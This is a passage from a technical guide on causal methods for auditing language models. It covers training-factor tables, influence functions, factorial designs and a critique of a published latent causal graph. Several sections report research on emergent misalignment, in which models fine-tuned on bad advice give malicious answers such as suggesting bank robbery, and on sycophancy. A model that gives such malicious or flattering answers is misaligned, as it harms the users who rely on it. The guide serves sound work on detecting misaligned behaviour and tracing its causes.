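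The choice also determines what counts as a false discovery. Naming P is an error if the hypothesis being tested is that a component has no total effect, but correct if the hypothesis is that it isn't an ancestor. An auditor who screens with regression and confirms with ablation switches from one hypothesis to the other, so P will pass the first test and fail the second.

A hidden common cause produces the same disagreement, so the auditor needs a further test. The auditor ablates the component again on new prompts while holding the later recorded components at their original values. If the score now moves, those components were offsetting a real effect. If it still doesn't, a hidden common cause is more likely.

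## Tracing misbehaviour to training factors

A correct list of components doesn't explain why training gave the model them. To investigate that, the auditor can build a different table with one row per training run. Its columns are the training data sources, the reward settings, the base model (the pretrained model that developers train further) and one or more behaviour scores.

Observational data is more valuable for tracing misbehaviour to training factors than to a network's internal components, because every experiment on a training factor requires training another model. Thousands of fine-tuned models are already public, and scoring one takes far less compute than training it.

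These records are also easier to misread. Suppose the table covers 1,000 models fine-tuned from four base models. It contains only four values of anything fixed before fine-tuning, such as the pretraining data, so the auditor can learn very little about the effects of those factors. Anything models inherit from a shared base can also be a hidden common cause of their scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single dimension dominates models' results on 39 benchmarks. Two behaviours could easily correlate across models just because both depend on general capability.

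### A causal graph of public models

*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) fitted a linear causal model to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models on six benchmarks. None of the benchmarks measures misbehaviour, but an auditor could apply the same method to behaviour scores.

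The leaderboard listed 4,576 models, and Jin and colleagues identified the base of 3,360. Their main graph covers only models fine-tuned from four bases. They assume that the six benchmark scores x are weighted sums of three hidden capabilities z, and that the capabilities affect one another with weights that depend on the base k:

x = Gz,  z = A_k z + noise

Treating each base as a separate dataset removes the influence of whatever its fine-tuned models share. The differences between bases also help to reveal the causal order. Take two capabilities, with z₁ = N₁ and z₂ = wz₁ + N₂, where w is 0.5 for one base and 2 for another. As in LiNGAM, independent component analysis recovers the noise terms for each base:

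- first base: N₁ = z₁ and N₂ = z₂ − 0.5z₁
- second base: N₁ = z₁ and N₂ = z₂ − 2z₁

Only N₁ is the same combination of capabilities for both bases, so z₁ must come first. Chen, Liu and Wang (2026) explain in *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* that this kind of method allows at most one Gaussian noise term. Their guarantee also requires at least as many datasets as hidden variables, with weights that differ enough between datasets.

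Jin and colleagues matched the three capabilities to benchmarks of general reasoning, instruction following and mathematics. The arrows had these weights:

| Arrow | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| general → instructions | 2.76 | 1.52 | 2.00 | 1.70 |
| general → maths | 0.06 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.22 |
| instructions → maths | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

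The data don't fully determine these weights. In the two-capability example, replacing z₂ with z₂ − z₁ changes the weights from 0.5 and 2 to −0.5 and 1, and the new model fits every record equally well. The difference between the bases is still 1.5, but the first weight is now negative.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and resolve it by choosing the version of each capability that best matches a single benchmark. Their matrices from before this step imply weights of about −0.39, −0.36, −0.08 and −0.13 for the arrow from instructions to maths, after rescaling to the table's units. The differences between bases are almost the same as in the table, but every weight is negative. The claim that better instruction following improves maths therefore depends on how they defined the capabilities.

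An experiment can test the claim more directly. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned models on IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, and measured the change in maths:

| Base | IFEval score | Maths score | Gain in maths predicted by the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% | about 10 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% | about 10 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% | about 10 points |

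The predicted gain in maths is the gain on IFEval multiplied by the weight in the graph. Maths improved for only two of the three base models, and by at most half the predicted amount. Jin and colleagues nevertheless count the experiment as support for the arrow.

The graph also depends on which models are used to fit it. Jin and colleagues left out a fifth base, Qwen2-7B, because the causal model fitted better without it. When they removed models that performed worse than their base, the weight from general capability to instruction following fell from 2.76 to 0.59 for Llama-3-8B. The published weights have no standard errors, so it is hard to tell how much of this instability is due to chance.

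Developers' choices are another source of bias. Jin and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning raises IFEval scores by about 14 points on average, but warn that this is a causal effect only if developers trained the different bases in similar ways. If teams that wanted a maths model tended to start from Qwen, the records would mix the effects of the base with those of the training data.

### From bad advice to a "toxic persona"

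In a laboratory, researchers can choose the training data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect answers to 6,000 questions from a single field, such as car maintenance. The resulting models gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. One, asked for ways to make money quickly, suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct answers in the same fields didn't give malicious answers.

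To find out what had changed inside the models, the team compared the average activity of 2.1 million sparse-autoencoder latents before and after fine-tuning. They took 1,000 latents whose activity had increased, steered GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest was active on toxic speech from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" latent.

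The study tested each link in the proposed chain by intervention:

| Link | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| data → misalignment | train on incorrect instead of correct answers | misalignment appeared |
| data → latent | the same | the latent became more active |
| latent → misalignment | steer towards the latent in the original model | misalignment appeared |
| latent → misalignment | steer away from it in the misaligned models | misalignment fell |

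These results don't show how much of the data's effect passes through the latent. Suppose bad data raises the latent by 2 units and misalignment by 8 points, and steering the latent up by one unit adds 3 points. In a linear model, 2 × 3 = 6 of the 8 points would pass through the latent. But Wang and colleagues chose steering strengths that produced large effects while keeping the text coherent, so they may not match the change that training caused. A better test would hold the latent at its original level in a misaligned model and measure how much misalignment remained.

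The effect of bad data was also far from linear. The latent's activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. An auditor whose table contained only runs with few bad examples would find no effect on the score, but might find one on the latent's activity.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated much of this work on four open-weight models. They read descriptions of the latents that fine-tuning had changed most and selected about 30 per model. About a fifth of these caused misalignment when steered. For three of the models, they added a comparison with latents drawn at random from the same lists. The selected latents produced average misalignment rates of 2.2% to 4.6%, compared with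 0.2% or less for the random ones. However, how much a latent changed during fine-tuning didn't predict the effect of steering with it, so an auditor can't assume that the latents training changed most drive the misbehaviour.

Vetter and colleagues then looked for the latents' origins in pretraining. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the latents that caused misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination near the top. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. A document that strongly activates a latent may therefore do little to cause the behaviour, at least during fine-tuning. The experiment can't rule out a larger effect during pretraining, when the model first learns the concepts.

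### A phrase learned from maths prompts

Sometimes an odd pattern in the data is enough to suggest where a behaviour came from. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined 10,000 of the prompts and responses used to fine-tune the language model Tulu-3. They ran the texts through a separate model and recorded which of its latents each text activated. They then looked for pairs of latents that occurred together unusually often, using the measure

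NPMI = ln[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / (−ln p(i, j))

where p(i) is the share of texts that activate latent i and p(i, j) the share that activate both. If two latents each occur in 1% of texts and occur together in 0.5%, the measure is 3.91/5.30 = 0.74. It is 0 for independent latents and 1 for latents that always occur together.

The search linked latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompts to latents for "hope" in the responses, because many answers to maths problems in the training data contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". The model that generated these answers had received a formatting instruction to include it.

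Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts that varied five features. Tulu-3 tended to use the phrase when a problem had several parts and involved a character, sometimes even for coding problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a different fine-tuned version of the same base model, never used it.

Varying the prompts was an intervention, so there is good evidence about what triggers the phrase. The link to the training data rests on correlation and the comparison with Llama, because the team didn't retrain Tulu-3 without those examples. The data are still by far the most likely source of such a distinctive sentence. A similar correlation would be much weaker evidence about the source of sycophancy, which could come from many parts of the data.

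### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. Let φ be a measure of the behaviour, θ the model's parameters, ℓ the loss on the example and w its weight in training. Then

dφ/dw = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to θ, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of that loss.

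Suppose a model has one parameter, and training minimises the sum of ½(θ − z)² over the examples 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The best θ is their average, 4, and H is 5. If the behaviour φ is θ itself, ∇φ is 1. For the example 10, ∇ℓ is 4 − 10 = −6, so its influence is 6/5 = 1.2, which means that removing it should lower θ by about 1.2. Retraining without it gives an average of 2.5, a drop of 1.5. The estimate is too small because it uses the slope for a tiny change in the example's weight to predict the effect of removing the example completely.

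In a language model, H is far too large to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used an approximation called EK-FAC to rank 5,900 examples of bad career advice by their influence on emergent misalignment. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the language model OLMo 3 7B, with 12 runs for each way of choosing what to remove:

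| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| none | about 45% |
| a random 20% | almost unchanged |
| the 20% with the most influence | about 40% |
| the 20% with the least influence | almost 55% |
| the 20% a safety classifier rated most harmful | no significant change |

The ranking contains information about what each group of examples does. But removing the most influential fifth prevented only a small part of the misalignment, because the remaining examples were enough to produce it. Training on a random 5% of the data produced about as much misalignment as training on all of it, so deleting a few influential examples is unlikely to fix such a model.

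The scores also depend on the model. When Paulo and colleagues used one model's scores to filter another's training data, the filtering still helped, but less than with the second model's own scores. For most models, they used a faster method that measures how closely each example's gradient lines up with the behaviour's gradient, and it worked almost as well as EK-FAC. *Concept Influence* (2026) uses the same kind of retraining check for sycophancy and an "evil" trait in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and likewise finds that bad examples differ in their effects.

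Retraining tests the ranking as a whole but doesn't limit false claims about individual examples. Each group in the table contains about 1,180 examples, and some of the "most influential" ones may have no effect. Testing them individually is impractical. Suppose one example changes the misalignment rate by 0.01 percentage points, and the rate varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. Detecting that effect at a z of 2 would take about 1.4 million runs. Error control is much more realistic for a few broad factors, such as whether to include a whole dataset.

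### A sixteen-run experiment

Suppose the auditor suspects four causes of sycophancy: sycophantic answers in the training data, a reward for user approval, a longer training run and the lack of a dataset of polite disagreements. With two levels per factor, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The auditor fine-tunes the same base model once with each combination, in random order and with a new random seed each time.

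Every run helps to estimate every effect. The estimated effect of a factor is the average score of the eight runs with it at its high level, minus the average of the eight with it at its low level. If σ is the standard deviation between identical runs, the variance of this difference is

σ²/8 + σ²/8 = σ²/4

so the standard error is σ/2. Changing one factor at a time would take 40 runs for the same precision, with eight for the starting point and eight for each of the four changes.

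The design can also detect factors that work together. Suppose the percentages of sycophantic answers, averaged over the other two factors, are:

| | No approval reward | Approval reward |
|---|---|---|
| No sycophantic training answers | 10 | 12 |
| Some sycophantic training answers | 14 | 32 |

The average effect of the training answers is (14 + 32)/2 − (10 + 12)/2 = 12 points, and the reward's is 10 points. Changing one factor at a time from the top-left cell would give estimates of only 4 and 2 points. The interaction is half the difference between the training answers' effects with and without the reward, which is (20 − 4)/2 = 8 points, and its standard error is also σ/2.

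The auditor runs ten tests, one for each of the four main effects and the six interactions between pairs of factors. If interactions among three or four factors are negligible, the auditor can estimate σ from the five estimates of those interactions. With an estimated σ of 3 points, each effect's standard error is 1.5 points. Holm's method at the 5% level then requires the largest of the ten effects to exceed about 7.2 points, with lower thresholds for the others. The three effects in the example would all pass, but a real effect of 4 points would probably not.

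Part of σ comes from scoring. If a model gives sycophantic answers 30% of the time and the auditor grades 440 independent answers, sampling alone contributes a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. Grading more answers reduces this part inexpensively, but doesn't reduce the variation from training.

By choosing the combinations carefully, the auditor can cover eight factors in 16 runs and estimate the main effects with the same precision. But they can't fully separate the interactions, because each interaction estimate combines the effects of several pairs of factors.

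Random assignment removes the bias from developers' choices, and using a single base model keeps differences between bases out of the comparison. But the results may not carry over to other bases, so an auditor who cares about several should make the base one of the factors. Small fine-tuning runs may also give different results from the full training of a deployed model.

The same 16 models can help connect training factors to components. The auditor records a latent's average activity in each model and estimates every factor's effect on it in the same way. The auditor has to choose a handful of latents beforehand because there are so few runs. Searching all two million with Holm's method would require an effect about 60 times its standard error, since five estimates give only a rough idea of σ. If a factor raises a chosen latent, the auditor can hold that latent at its original level in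 the affected models to see how much of the sycophancy depends on it.

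## Judging a published causal graph of a model's features

Researchers have begun to publish causal graphs of language models' features, so an auditor may start from a finished graph instead of learning one. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, fitted a linear SEM to sparse-autoencoder latents from GPT-2 Medium. They studied reasoning, not misbehaviour, but an auditor who followed the same steps to study sycophancy would run into the same problems.

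### The pipeline

Meherab and colleagues took 300 questions from each of three reasoning benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA) and built a separate graph for each:

1. Run GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, on each prompt and average the residual stream at layer 12 over the tokens.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder with 256 latents on these averages, keeping exactly 13 latents active per prompt.
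3. Take the 64 latents that are active most often and fit a linear SEM to them, with penalties for extra arrows and for loops.
4. Compare latents that have many outgoing arrows with latents chosen at random. The result is a "causal fidelity score".

The graphs have 226 arrows for ARC-Challenge, 260 for StrategyQA and 234 for LogiQA. The average fidelity score is 5.65, compared with 1.03 for choosing latents at random, 2.48 for choosing the most active ones and 3.38 for choosing those whose activity varies most. Meherab and colleagues report p-values below 0.0001 for all three comparisons. They conclude that the graph helps separate latents that are merely active from those that are causally upstream.

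The paper attributes its loop penalty to DAGMA, but the formula it prints is the one from NOTEARS. The penalty is about 0.0005 for the paper's graphs, which the paper treats as zero. Two latents that affected each other with weights of 0.15 would give the same penalty, so the graphs may still contain loops.

### Arrows within a single layer

The autoencoder computes all 64 latents from the same vector, so no latent is an input to another. A latent at one token can affect layer 12 at a later token only through generated text, and the records cover only the prompts. So if an arrow means that changing one latent inside GPT-2 changes another, the correct causal graph of these 64 variables has no arrows, and every published arrow is a false discovery.

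The latents can still be correlated, because the prompt and the earlier layers drive all of them. A linear SEM that assumes causal sufficiency can represent these common causes only as arrows between the latents. The arrows' directions also mean little. Reisach and colleagues showed for pairs of variables that squared error favours arrows from the lower-variance variable to the higher-variance one, and Meherab and colleagues don't report rescaling the latents.

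Some arrows may not even reflect a real correlation. There are 2,016 pairs of latents, so testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about 100 links even if all the latents were independent. None of the reported p-values tests an arrow. They are for comparisons of average fidelity scores over 15 runs (five random seeds on each of three datasets).

### What the fidelity score measures

The score is supposed to come from interventions. To "ablate" a latent, however, Meherab and colleagues set its column to zero in the table of records and recalculate the other latents with the fitted weights. They don't change anything in GPT-2. Because the equations are linear, the measured effect of a latent reduces to

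effect = average outgoing weight × total activity over the prompts

A latent with outgoing weights of 0.2 and 0.4 and a total activity of 50 has an effect of 0.3 × 50 = 15. The effect would still be 15 if the weights had nothing to do with GPT-2's computation.

The fidelity score then pairs 20 latents that have many outgoing arrows with 20 random ones, divides the first effect in each pair by the second, and averages the ratios. A random latent with no outgoing arrows has an effect of zero. To avoid dividing by zero, the formula replaces any effect below 0.001 with 0.001, and caps each ratio at 10. When paired with a zero-effect latent, the latent with an effect of 15 would get a ratio of 15,000, capped at 10, and a latent with an effect of only 0.01 would also get 10.

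Meherab and colleagues say that many ratios reach the cap of 10 for this reason. If 52% of the random latents had no outgoing arrows and every other pair had a ratio of 1, the average would be 0.52 × 10 + 0.48 × 1 = 5.68. Missing arrows could therefore account for the entire reported score of 5.65.

They call 5.65 a lower bound because the cap only reduces ratios. But a ratio with a zero denominator has no meaningful size, and the score might well be lower if the comparison used only random latents with outgoing arrows, an improvement they suggest.

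The random baseline is also puzzling. If half the latents have no outgoing arrows, a quarter of random pairs will compare a latent that has some with one that has none. These pairs would normally score 10, which alone would add 2.5 to the average. The reported baseline is 1.03, with the same value and spread to three decimal places on all three datasets. A baseline this low fits the printed formula only if very few latents lack outgoing arrows, and in that case the explanation for the capped ratios is wrong.

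A random graph scored close to 1, but this control may give the method only weak support. If the graph's 226 arrows were placed uniformly at random, only about two of the 64 latents would have no outgoing arrows, so few ratios would reach the cap. A fairer control would give each latent as many outgoing arrows as it has in the learned graph and randomise where they lead.

Fitting and scoring used the same 300 prompts. Scoring on new prompts would show how well the arrows predict activity outside the fitted data. This matters because, with 300 records, regressing one latent on 63 unrelated ones explains about 21% of its variance by chance. The penalty on arrows reduces this overfitting by an unknown amount. New prompts wouldn't fix the fidelity score, because a latent without outgoing arrows has an effect of zero on any prompt.

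The LogiQA result also gives reason for doubt. The histogram of prompt lengths shows these prompts at close to zero words, because the dataset stores the context in separate fields. Yet LogiQA has the highest fidelity score, 5.77, which Meherab and colleagues link to its cleaner deductive structure. If GPT-2 received almost none of the text, it performed no deduction that the graph could capture.

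### What the graph does show

At most, the graph summarises which latents help to predict which others across 300 prompts. It can help find groups of related latents or choose what to ablate. It can't show the order of steps in a chain of reasoning, because averaging over each prompt's tokens discards their order.

Meherab and colleagues concede several limitations. Their model is linear, their latents come from one layer, and they tested only GPT-2 Medium. The two competing rankings are simplified versions of existing methods. A classifier identified which benchmark a prompt came from with 100% accuracy using the latents, which may reflect the format of the prompts. They warn readers to treat the graphs as partial evidence. They don't mention that latents from one layer can't affect one another.

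A causal test would use latents from several layers, ablate the earlier ones in GPT-2 itself, and check whether the later ones change as the arrows predict. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) trains an autoencoder together with a graph of its features, then adds and ablates features to measure their causal effects. For 20 of 26 concepts, it took the two leading features of an ordinary autoencoder to exceed the effect of one feature from the graph-guided version. These experiments measure each feature's effect on its concept but do not test the arrows between features.

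### Running the analysis on a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes controls that would have revealed some of these problems. Its random-weight demonstration, described earlier, used 300 sentences and BERT, an older language model. Correcting for multiple tests removes the correlations, but a probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance. No such correction removes that result, because random layers still pass on information about the words.

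The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis again on B randomised copies of the network. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. The paper applied the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 copies for each:

| What the probe predicted | Model | Better than guessing | Better than random networks |
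|---|---|---|---|
| sentiment of film reviews | BERT | every layer | no layer |
| parts of speech | BERT | yes | middle layers only |
| location of named places | Pythia-160M | yes | by the final layers |

The random copies in the third test kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. These embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude, and the figure was still about 38% after the random layers. Much of the apparent map of the world was therefore already in the embeddings.

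A layer that does no better than the random copies may still have learned something. In the sentiment test, the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers but didn't reach significance.

An auditor could run the pipeline of Meherab and colleagues on randomised copies of GPT-2 Medium in the same way. Another control takes less compute because it needs no further passes through the model. The auditor shuffles each latent's column separately, which destroys every relationship between latents, and fits the graph again. If graphs fitted to shuffled tables had 90 arrows on average, chance alone could explain about 40% of the 226 arrows. Neither control would reveal the same-layer problem. Training may well create stronger correlations between latents than random weights do, but those correlations still wouldn't be effects of one latent on another.

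### Four ways to be wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to declare three things: what questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. It then separates four kinds of failure, all of which apply to the concept graphs:

- Estimation error comes from limited data and arbitrary choices. The arrows rest on 300 prompts and have no standard errors.
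- Misfit means that even the best explanation of the chosen kind is poor. At most 13 of the 64 latents are active on any prompt, so the average latent is zero at least 80% of the time, which suits a linear model badly. The paper reports the error of each fitted graph but not the error without any arrows, so readers can't tell how much the arrows explain.
- Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations fit equally well. Reversing an arrow can leave the fit to the correlations unchanged.
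- In a mismatched claim, the researcher measures one thing and draws a conclusion about another. Here, co-occurrence becomes "causal dependencies".

More data doesn't resolve non-identifiability, as a small example in the paper shows. Two components, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Keeping only A, only B or both reproduces the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't determine whether to keep A or B, because they are interchangeable.

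Intervening on the components distinguishes the candidate explanations. With an input of 0, setting A to 1 changes the output to 1, which B alone can't explain. Setting B to 1 likewise rules out A alone, so the researcher has to include both. In a large network, it is much harder to know which interventions would distinguish the candidates.

### Whether the latents are meaningful

A correct arrow in a causal graph is of little use if the latents it connects are artefacts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary and randomised Pythia models. A language model wrote a description of each latent and then used it to predict where the latent was active. In many settings, the descriptions predicted activity about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, especially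 when the models were larger. The trained models' latents did differ in that those in later layers depended less on single tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead randomised parts of the autoencoder and let training change them only slightly or not at all. These versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits to the model's knowledge. In artificial data with 3,200 known features of varying frequency, three of four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

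Meherab and colleagues also used a TopK design, which counts in their favour. But they trained their autoencoder, which has more than 500,000 weights, on 300 averaged vectors per dataset, while Korznikov and colleagues trained theirs on 500 million tokens.

### Earlier tests of circuits

A circuit is a small part of a network that supposedly performs a task. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three common claims about circuits into statistical tests:

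- The circuit works as well as the whole model. On random inputs, each should beat the other about half the time, and the test allowed between 40% and 60%.
- The rest of the model can't do the task. Once the circuit is removed, the remaining network's performance should be statistically independent of the original model's.
- The circuit has no unnecessary connections. Removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit. A Bonferroni correction covers all the connections tested.

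They applied the tests to two hand-built circuits and four that researchers had found in trained models:

| Circuit | Matches the model | Rest can't do the task | Nothing unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| two hand-built circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| continuing a repeated phrase | fail | pass | pass |
| completing Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| naming the recipient (GPT-2 small) | fail | fail | fail |
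| choosing a later year (GPT-2 small) | fail | fail | fail |

A pass only means that the test found no violation, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the first two tests miss one.

The two failed GPT-2 circuits still reproduced the model's behaviour more faithfully than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. However, removing about half the connections from the later-year circuit, or a fifth from the recipient-naming one, made little difference.

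The tests also showed that a circuit is not necessarily correct just because removing it does a lot of damage. With one common type of patching, replacing only the activations in either GPT-2 circuit did more harm than replacing those throughout the whole model.

All these tests run the language model itself with parts replaced. The concept-graph study came two years later and tested its arrows only in the fitted equations.

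### Matching the wording to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims by the evidence they require. Recorded observations support claims about association, and interventions support claims about average effects on the tested prompts. A claim about what would have happened in a particular case needs further assumptions about what stays fixed. By this standard, the concept graphs support only claims about association, despite the simulated ablations.

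In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% could be read as stronger than their evidence. The figure is rough. A language model did the main labelling, and treating phrases such as "the circuit" more leniently lowered the figure to 47%. Repeating the labelling with the same model and a fixed prompt gave 42%. Joshi and colleagues stress that the study measures wording, not whether the findings are wrong.

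Lin and Liu also ask researchers to state how their conclusions would change if each assumption failed. For the concept graphs, this would have meant stating that none of the arrows has to be causal if causal sufficiency fails.

### A checklist for readers

| Question | Fault in the concept graphs |
|---|---|
| Can one variable physically affect another? | All 64 latents come from layer 12. |
| Did the researchers intervene on the model itself? | They changed values only in the fitted equations. |
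| Do the random comparisons have a fair chance? | Random latents often have no outgoing arrows, so their effect is zero. |
| Does the error limit cover the claims being made? | The p-values compare average scores and test no arrow. |
| Do the arrows predict anything on new prompts? | Fitting and scoring used the same 300 prompts. |
| Would the directions survive a change of units? | The fit uses squared error, with no reported rescaling. |
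| Does a random network or a shuffled table give a similar graph? | The study reports neither control. |
| Did the model receive the task? | The LogiQA prompts were almost empty, yet scored highest. |
| Does the wording match the evidence? | The study presents co-occurrence as causal dependence. |
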